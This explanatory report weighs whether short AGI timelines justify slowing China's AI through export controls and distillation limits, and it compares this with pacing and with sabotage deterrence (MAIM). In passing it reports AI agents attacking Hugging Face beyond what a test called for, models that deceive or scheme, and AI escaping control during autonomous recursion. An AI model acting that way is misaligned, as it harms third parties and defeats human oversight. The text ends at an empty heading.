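# Slowing a Rival's AI: Whether Short AGI Timelines Justify It, and What the Argument Costs

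## The argument and the terms it uses

Slowing a rival's AI means acting to delay another state's or company's progress in artificial intelligence. The United States has done this to China on a large scale since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The case for such measures usually depends on a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, is only a few years away. If so, the argument goes, delaying a rival by a few months may matter more than almost anything else a government could do with the same money and political capital. Researchers call a forecast of when AI will reach a given level a timeline, and call it short if the date is near.

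Not long ago, "slowing down AI" meant slowing all of it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed three things the phrase could cover: less progress across the board, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to whole categories of work until people could be confident of their safety. The first objection she addressed, from the blogger Scott Alexander, was that such a campaign would mostly slow the United States and let others win the arms race. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of American policy, writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), an essay for The Cairo Review, that researchers worried about misuse of AI had proposed restricting compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. By his account, that general worry narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022, and Washington came to want American companies to pursue AGI while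 it held Chinese ones back.

The main actors are the American and Chinese governments, and neither behaves quite as a simple race would predict. President Donald Trump opposes slowing American development and says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Yet according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that also publishes on AI risk, his administration approved sales to China of the H200, one of the best chips made by the American firm Nvidia, in January 2026, and Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it to protect China's own chip industry. The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI also competing. China's developers are a mix of large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

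### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI may come soon.
2. Whoever has it first, or holds a clear lead in it, gains great power over everyone else.
3. The rival would use that power badly.
4. Measures available now can delay the rival, and can do so in time.
5. The delay is worth more than it costs.

So one should accept the sacrifices needed to delay the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs and criticizes a similar argument, which it calls AGI Racing. AGI Racing has roughly the same first three premises and adds that some other actor is racing to AGI or soon will be. It concludes that one should avoid slowing oneself and try to slow one's competitors. The argument above calls only for the second, so a government could accept all its premises and still hold its own laboratories back.

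The argument does not strictly need a rival that is racing, because on its premises a rival that would reach AGI in a few years without hurrying is still worth delaying. But a rival that hurries less will reach AGI later, which makes delaying it less valuable, so it matters whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing for other kinds of progress because of industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a more skeptical view, that the stronger race narrative comes almost wholly from the West and that the race to AGI that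 exists is mainly among American companies.

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve it for systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. For Rendall and colleagues, AGI need only cover most cognitive tasks. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates have shortened quickly since, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Company leaders tend to name earlier dates. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to have arrived by that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues from recent progress in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of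 the code at major AI companies. He sells what he is forecasting, which is a reason for caution but hardly a refutation. The premise is only that AGI *may* come soon. A one-in-five chance would satisfy it, but if a delay is valuable only when AGI does come soon, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be if AGI were certain to come soon.

The premise about power has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, AGI confers a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Proponents usually argue that AGI would automate most labour, that this would speed up economic growth and research, and that the resulting economic and technical superiority would lead to military superiority. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The free world must prevail*, expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Many proponents add recursive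 self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that a small lead could widen very fast. Rendall and colleagues report two doubts. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Anthropic takes the weak form. It says in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. This choice affects how much a delay matters. If there is a threshold beyond which one side dominates for good, a three-month delay could decide which side that is. In a continuing contest, the same delay gives something closer to three months' advantage, though an advantage that compounds would be worth more.

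In the American debate, the claim that the rival would use its power badly is a claim about authoritarian government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns of repression at home and military dominance abroad. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may remove that dependence, and it cites the facial recognition and mass surveillance already in use in Xinjiang. Triolo objects that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no link to the military. Anthropic, writing a year later, says that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models. Both statements can be true, since an army can buy a civilian product. A government concerned only with its own security can rely on a weaker claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that any opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, whatever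 its politics, an argument Beijing can also make about Washington.

The premise about measures depends largely on the words "in time". A ban on chipmaking machines that starts to hurt Chinese factories in 2032 does nothing to delay a Chinese AGI in 2029. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* treats the belief that chip controls will throttle China's own chip production as an implicit assumption of American policy that should be examined. The last premise requires weighing months against lost sales, retaliation, and the chance of agreeing on safety rules, none of which is measured in months. Triolo thinks the controls block such rules, while Anthropic thinks a large American lead makes productive talks more likely.

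### Three dates

Much confusion in this debate comes from mixing up three dates: when the rival will reach AGI, when the rival expects to reach it, and when we will reach it. Nobody knows the first date, so policymakers have to work with an outside estimate of it, which this report calls "the rival's timeline".

Suppose an American laboratory will reach AGI in January 2029 and a Chinese laboratory will reach it in July 2029 if nothing slows it. Officials in Beijing don't expect AGI before 2035. A lead is the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's, so the American lead is six months. It depends only on the two actual dates, not on Beijing's forecast. A new export control that delays the Chinese laboratory by six months would double the lead to a year.

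Beijing's own forecast of when AGI will arrive affects how it responds to the control, although it isn't part of that calculation. Officials who expect AGI in 2035 will probably treat the control as a hostile trade measure and subsidise their own chipmakers, while those who expect it in 2029 have reason to see an attempt to shut them out of something decisive, and to retaliate while they can. An American analyst who wrongly assumes that Beijing expects AGI when Washington does will therefore misjudge the reaction, even with a perfect estimate of Chinese capabilities.

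Anthropic's favourable scenario gives two of the three dates. In it, American laboratories release much stronger models in 2028 and China gains similar ones in 2029 or 2030, assuming Washington tightens its controls first. There is far less evidence about the date China's leaders themselves expect. In 2025, Triolo guessed that officials in Beijing knew of the American idea that the first to AGI wins but had probably not thought through its implications.

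The American and Chinese dates are also linked. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, copied model outputs and espionage. To the extent that China's progress is derived, a change in the American date also moves the Chinese one.

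### The slowing measures

A slowing measure is any action meant to delay a rival's AI. Six kinds come up again and again.

- Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. AI needs specialised chips in great numbers, so whoever controls the supply can cap a rival's compute. According to 80,000 Hours, the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds, out of China since 2019, and American rules have barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips require since December 2024.
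- Cutting off rented compute abroad. A company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in Malaysia. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese use of overseas data centres above the equivalent of roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.
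- Limits on distillation. To distil a model is to train another on its outputs, which copies part of its ability cheaply. American laboratories try to detect and block the accounts that do this on a large scale, and Anthropic wants a law stating that such copying is illegal.
- Protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model without the cost of making it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft alongside the chip controls.
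- Talent restrictions. A state can keep its own researchers at home, bar the rival's, or hire them away. These options can work against each other. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Sending them home would give China researchers it now lacks, though she doubts that such flows would change much during a slowdown.
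- Sabotage. This covers cyberattacks on a rival's data centres and physical strikes against them. The other five measures withhold something from the rival; sabotage attacks what it already has, which puts it close to preventive action, a strike now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

Companies can use some of these measures against each other. A laboratory can block distillation by any competitor, and Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes laboratories publishing less research that is useful to others. A company cannot impose export controls, but it can lobby for them, as Anthropic does.

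### Slowing, racing and pacing

Slowing a rival means delaying the date it reaches AGI. Racing means speeding up one's own AI development, or accepting more risk in it, in order to get there first. Pacing means deliberately slowing one's own progress so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, stresses that pacing does not mean halting training. It also differs from withholding a finished model from release, since capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

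One actor can want to slow a rival's AI, speed up the spread of its own country's AI, and slow the improvement of AI models in general. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic asked Washington to tighten chip controls and deter distillation, and to speed up the use and export of American AI. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement of the models themselves. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined slowing down, keeping authoritarian states from building AI first and "holding the line on export controls" in one programme.

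A little algebra shows how the pieces fit. Call the lead *L*, the delay that slowing measures impose on the rival *d*, and the delay that pacing imposes on oneself *p*, all in months. The lead afterwards is

*L* + *d* − *p*.

In the invented case, the American lead is six months and an export control delays China by another six, so American laboratories that pace by four months still lead by eight. Amodei's limit on pacing is that *p* must not exceed the lead, because otherwise unpaced Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is why someone who wants to slow down at home may also want to slow China. Racing would widen the lead too, but it would sacrifice the caution that pacing is meant to allow, especially if it relied on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit by law.

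The formula overstates how much pacing shortens the lead if the rival's progress depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader; when the leader slows, they have less to follow. If a share *k* of the American delay passes through to China, the lead becomes *L* + *d* − (1 − *k*)*p*. With *k* at one half, the same four months of pacing shorten the lead by only two. Qian raises a different difficulty. When people in Washington told her that a bigger lead would make them comfortable with pacing, she asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer.

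### Four positions

People who accept the whole argument want to slow the rival now, by most of the means listed above short of sabotage. Their position depends on whether these measures gain enough months, early enough, to outweigh their drawbacks.

Others would deter the rival by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to a decisive advantage. This does not require a lead, but each side must see the other's progress well enough to know when to act, and must believe that the other would act.

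A third group holds that the date of AGI should not drive policy. They ask instead whether power comes from reaching AGI first or from the slower work of adopting AI across an economy and an army. Anthropic gives this group some support when it writes in its paper that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

The remaining position is that Washington and Beijing should agree to slow down together. The two governments set up an incident hotline in September 2026. The case for an agreement depends on whether each side could verify that the other was complying. Some people combine these positions. Amodei would keep the export controls while pursuing an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject racing, would put cooperation first and perhaps add some carefully designed deterrence.

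## The case for slowing the rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed much of the current argument in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series, which includes *The free world must prevail*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He therefore wanted the United States to protect its laboratories' secrets from Chinese spies and keep a lead of a year or two, because a lead of a month or two would leave no time to stop and fix a dangerous system.

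Amodei made a narrower case in January 2025, just after DeepSeek had come close to the best American models at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called chip controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", though many people had concluded from DeepSeek's success that the controls had failed. He reasoned that a company that learns to do more with each chip will use the savings to train stronger models, so it still wants as many chips as it can get. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them.

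In a February 2025 statement about the Paris AI summit, Anthropic said AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Testifying to the Senate for the company that December, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within the U.S. government's control and criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly.

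### Two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic tries to explain why American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones but models that are only some months ahead. It argues that Chinese companies get around the controls through smuggling, rented chips and distillation. If Washington closes these routes now, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

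Anthropic expects the lead to grow because compute advantages compound. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it get more out of its chips. As AI models do more of the research, the chips also run the models doing that work. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

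In the favourable scenario, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. American and allied security teams use the best models to repair their networks before Chinese hackers have anything comparable. More countries buy American AI and join the United States in setting rules for it, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade.

In the unfavourable scenario, Washington has loosened the controls or left their loopholes open. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and army. Its military hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI services across poorer countries.

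American policy accounts for nearly all the difference between the two scenarios. Beijing spends heavily on chips in both, but in the favourable one the spending isn't enough. Anyone who thinks China would find another route to compute will therefore find that scenario too optimistic.

Outside estimates offer a rough check on the 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, almost exactly Anthropic's range. However, the United States may already have that advantage. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria puts American compute at more than 30 million H100 equivalents, against about one million Chinese-designed chips in China and almost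 another million that Chinese companies can rent abroad. By that conversion, China should already be a year or more behind.

ChinaTalk puts the actual gap at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American ones. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks reachable, but only if Washington cuts off nearly all the help Chinese laboratories get from following. Some of that help comes from published research and from ideas researchers share in conversation, which export controls do not cover. To reach 24 months, the United States would also need a widening compute gap to lengthen its lead considerably.

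### How a lead buys time for safety

The May paper is mostly about power. In September, Amodei put safety at the centre of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he explains that two things changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not call for an attack. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

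Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive or scheme in any serious way, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

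That time has to come out of the American lead, since Amodei does not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead. Qian quotes him as writing that a key part of pacing is to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

If the American lead is six and a half months, the middle of ChinaTalk's estimate, American companies that slowed by 12 months would end up five and a half months behind, and those that slowed by 24 months would end up 17 and a half months behind. If safety requires a slowdown of one to two years, American companies would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to avoid falling behind. Each month of Chinese delay would add a month that they could spend on making their systems safe, which is the strongest reason for someone worried about AI safety to support slowing China.

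The argument also requires a reason to object if China goes ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's answer that Chinese projects will either run the alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing" or, if they avoid those risks, be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control yet assumes it will obey the Chinese state. Amodei's answer meets this objection for China because it covers both cases. The objection has more force against the American side, because a lead in systems that their makers cannot control is worth little.

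Some evidence supports the claim that American companies are more careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. But those tests measured misuse, and Amodei wrote out of concern about loss of control. His main example came from OpenAI, and he acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

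The arithmetic is less favourable if American pacing also slows the Chinese laboratories that follow behind, because measures that stop them from following remove that effect. Suppose that Chinese companies now trail by six and a half months and lose half a month for every month that American companies slow down. Suppose also that cutting them off would put them 13 and a half months behind but leave them unaffected by later American pacing. The American lead after pacing would then be:

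| American pacing | Lead if China can follow | Lead if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |

The one-half figure is invented, and no real cut-off would be complete. But the example shows that slowing China can add a lot to a short pause and very little to the year-long one that Amodei thinks would help most. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and lose less of its lead than many people think, even without an agreement with China.

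### Why nearness strengthens the case

Amodei believes that if AGI is very close, export controls are more important rather than too late. In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he predicts that his measures, if executed well, would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, which he calls "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important". On this view, delaying China by a year between now and 2031 matters more than the same delay a decade later.

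Part of the case for slowing a rival is that compounding favors whoever is ahead when AI systems begin to do most AI research. Anthropic thinks people may look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, because American companies currently lead in models, chips and capital.

Another reason to act early is that government is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei argued that powerful AI is likely if AI keeps improving with scale for another year or two, while legislation takes years. If Congress waits for proof that AGI is near, it will probably not act until after AGI arrives.

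The measures still have to work in time. Limits on distillation and rented chips could do so quickly, since Chinese companies use both every day. A ban on chipmaking machines takes longer. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, tells ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025. These machines print circuits on chips. At that rate, he thinks, China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade, and cutting off the machines would preserve the American advantage into the 2030s. Preserving it that long matters less to people who expect AGI in 2028.

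### What Amodei asks for, and what Congress has done

According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, the September essay urges policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants to keep the restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

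The November sequel turns to American laboratories. Amodei proposes that Congress write a law for frontier AI around five principles:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to submit to testing and audits;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- the law would pace frontier development itself.

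He continues to oppose an outright halt, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable.

Congress is much closer to acting on China than on American laboratories. Three bills, described in the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), cover most of the September requests but not the one on distillation. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the White House has added provisions to it on Chinese use of overseas data centres. The Match Act would compel American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. By early November all three were in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the administration had not endorsed them.

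The bills have since cleared a bigger hurdle. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding them to the final defence package, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the package and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

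A scandal probably did more than forecasts of AGI to bring this about. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded Congress to drop a similar bill, the Gain AI Act. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers of both parties pushed for stricter controls after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed the provisions. So the bills may pass with the votes of many people who have no view on when AGI will arrive.

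### Restraint, cooperation and pressure at once

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls Amodei's programme contradictory because Amodei proposes to restrict China while conceding that global pacing needs its cooperation.

Restraint at home and pressure on China are fairly compatible, since the pressure makes the restraint possible. Cooperation is harder to combine with pressure, and Amodei's proposal is cautious about it. He wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check whether they comply. He regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In November he welcomed the new incident hotline with Beijing, but he did not suggest relaxing the controls in return for anything.

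The usual defence is that a lead strengthens a country's bargaining position, which is why Anthropic expects talks to go better with a large one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends extending the American lead, both to buy time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in international negotiations. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, also proposes that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

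The reasoning is that a government far behind has little to gain from an unrestricted race and should welcome limits on the leader. If the two sides are level, each may hope to win and refuse any limit. But Washington also has to offer something Beijing wants. The obvious offer would be to relax the export controls, but Amodei wants to keep them. That leaves American restraint, with American companies holding back their next models if Chinese companies accept inspection and do the same. This offer becomes more valuable to Beijing as the American lead grows.

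It conflicts with pacing, however, because the same months cannot provide both leverage and time for safety work. If the measures extend the lead to 18 months and American companies then spend 12 of them on safety, they are six months ahead, about where they are now, and Washington has lost most of the leverage the longer lead was supposed to provide. Washington could keep its leverage by refusing to slow down until China agrees to slow down too, but Amodei wants pacing among democracies whether or not China joins. The defence works best for someone who would use a large lead to get a deal quickly, before spending much of it on safety.

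Others doubt that pressure leads to cooperation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads Amodei's June essay as Cold War logic, in which cooperation mainly means an alliance of democracies behind export controls. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute accepts his view of the dangers but argues that, if they are as large as he believes, one coalition cannot govern them. Amodei can reply that he also proposes global coordination, and that democracies can start without waiting for it. The hotline gives some support to both sides. Washington and Beijing agreed to it when the American lead was only about six months, so limited cooperation did not require a commanding lead. But a hotline requires far less of either government than a slowdown would.

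A more immediate problem is that Washington may adopt only the half of the programme aimed at China. Trump agrees with Amodei about staying ahead but has called efforts to slow American AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", KPBS reports. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". By that logic there is never a good time to give up some of the lead for safety. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's legislative proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If the three export bills pass and the pacing law does not, China will be slower and American laboratories will have more room for caution but no obligation to use it.

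## The case for deterring a rival by threat of sabotage

Amodei wants a long American lead so that American companies have time to be careful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a rival would accept one. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They expect that a state that sees a rival nearing sole control of superintelligence will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

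The paper predicts that great powers will behave this way by default, and proposes that they organise the threat so that it restrains everyone and nobody has to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the prediction with the proposal. The distinction matters because a government could believe the prediction and respond by defending its data centres instead of adopting the proposal.

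On this account, a state would accept the risks of sabotaging a rival's AI project because the rival's superintelligence would threaten it whether or not the rival kept control. The rival may gain a decisive advantage if it controls the system, perhaps even by neutralising other states' nuclear weapons, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Promises would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, that Russia would take no comfort from an assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

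### From detection to restraint

Governments must first detect a rival's AI project. Frontier AI is hard to hide, since it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also think most laboratories have lax security. They point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, so governments don't need to accept any theory about superintelligence before they start looking.

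A state that finds a large AI project must then judge whether it is a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want anyone to attack data centres that merely run consumer services. The clearest line they offer is "intelligence recursion", the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research and development fully autonomously instead of assisting people as it does today. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing all the research themselves. A recursion would widen a small lead very fast, and it would involve so little human oversight that the state running it might lose control of the result.

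If the project crosses the line, the state chooses a response from what the paper calls an escalation ladder. The ladder starts with covert interference with the project, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and shows it how seriously the state takes the matter.

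Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rival to anticipate all this and avoid the most dangerous kinds of development. If it goes ahead anyway, it must spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses inspections and talks, they say, other states will have ample confirmation of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They don't name those steps, but presumably mean the upper rungs of the ladder.

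In the longer run, the threat is supposed to lead to agreements. A state exposed to sabotage has a reason to accept inspections that show its project is harmless, and inspections would let governments rely less on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

MAIM therefore requires governments to leave their own AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. This is awkward for anyone who also wants to stop China from stealing American models. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to American racing should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can see into a project and disrupt it by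 cyberattack are less likely to resort to missiles. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending the MAIM paper goes further and counts model theft as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

Under MAD, each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had any reason to strike first. A nuclear state has to respond only if someone attacks it, whereas under MAIM a state has to act before any attack, based on its judgement of what a rival's research will lead to. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

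Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War balance. That balance held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, but MAIM makes first strikes a standing policy. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find MAIM weaker on each.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
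|---|---|---|
| Red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in time to respond | Projects may be hidden, or their power misjudged |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to reply | Unclear |
| Success of the response | Very likely | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild |
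| Control of the weapon | Warheads can't launch themselves | AI may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few states think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether a state could strike back after an attack. It doesn't depend on attribution either, because a project's owner will fear sabotage whether or not anyone can trace it.

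The reply works for retaliation but only partly for attribution. If an American training run fails for no apparent reason, the company may blame its own engineers. Even if it suspects sabotage, it won't know which government objected, or to what. The lower rungs of the ladder are meant to send a message, but an anonymous attack conveys very little. The reply also doesn't address the other rows of the table, including the three that most critics attack (the red line, the warning and the success of the response).

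### Can a state see a bid coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may have too little warning of a rival's progress for deterrence to work. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Governments can count chips and data centres, but those counts may be a poor measure of progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. There are also many laboratories to monitor, at least a dozen of them in the United States.

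Arnold describes two errors Washington could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had superintelligence. More spying could make things worse, because a government can't easily tell whether a foreign spy is checking on its progress or stealing its research. Each side would also have a motive to spread false reports that its AI was weaker than it was.

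China may be able to monitor American AI work more easily than the United States can monitor China's. Arnold thinks Western laboratories are less secure and Chinese ones harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a lot by releasing their models openly. To the extent he is right, the deterrence is less mutual than its name suggests.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would improve visibility. David Abecassis, writing for himself in *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the point about inspections circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a line, but without inspections they can't tell whether it has. He thinks they could avoid this problem only by making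 a threat unconnected with dangerous AI, which is closer to blackmail.

The first half of the answer is better, but it relies on the paper's prediction that frightened states would attack each other's AI projects anyway. If they would, a doctrine that makes them start small and talk is an improvement. If they would mostly hesitate, the doctrine gives them a new reason to attack on bad evidence.

### Where the line is

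Even with perfect information, a state would have to decide how much progress is too much. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can rise gradually. Abecassis and Delaney both call this salami slicing, in which the leader takes many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger, since laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect behaviour. Delaney adds that no one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

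Their main example helps them less. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where that line is. This shows that a vague threat can deter, but what it deters includes some of the sabotage on which MAIM depends, so vagueness does not favour the saboteur over the target. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, and suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

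Waiting until a rival has fully autonomous research may also be too late. Abecassis says this is about the last point at which anyone could react, with little margin for error. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, both of which outsiders can monitor. He admits this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier lines, but expect inspections to make them possible.

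Amodei's proposed law against full recursive self-improvement would also keep American companies on the safe side of the line that Hendrycks proposes, though that is not its purpose. Embedded evaluators could help to show that the companies were staying there, but Beijing would still have to believe the evaluators.

### Is delay enough?

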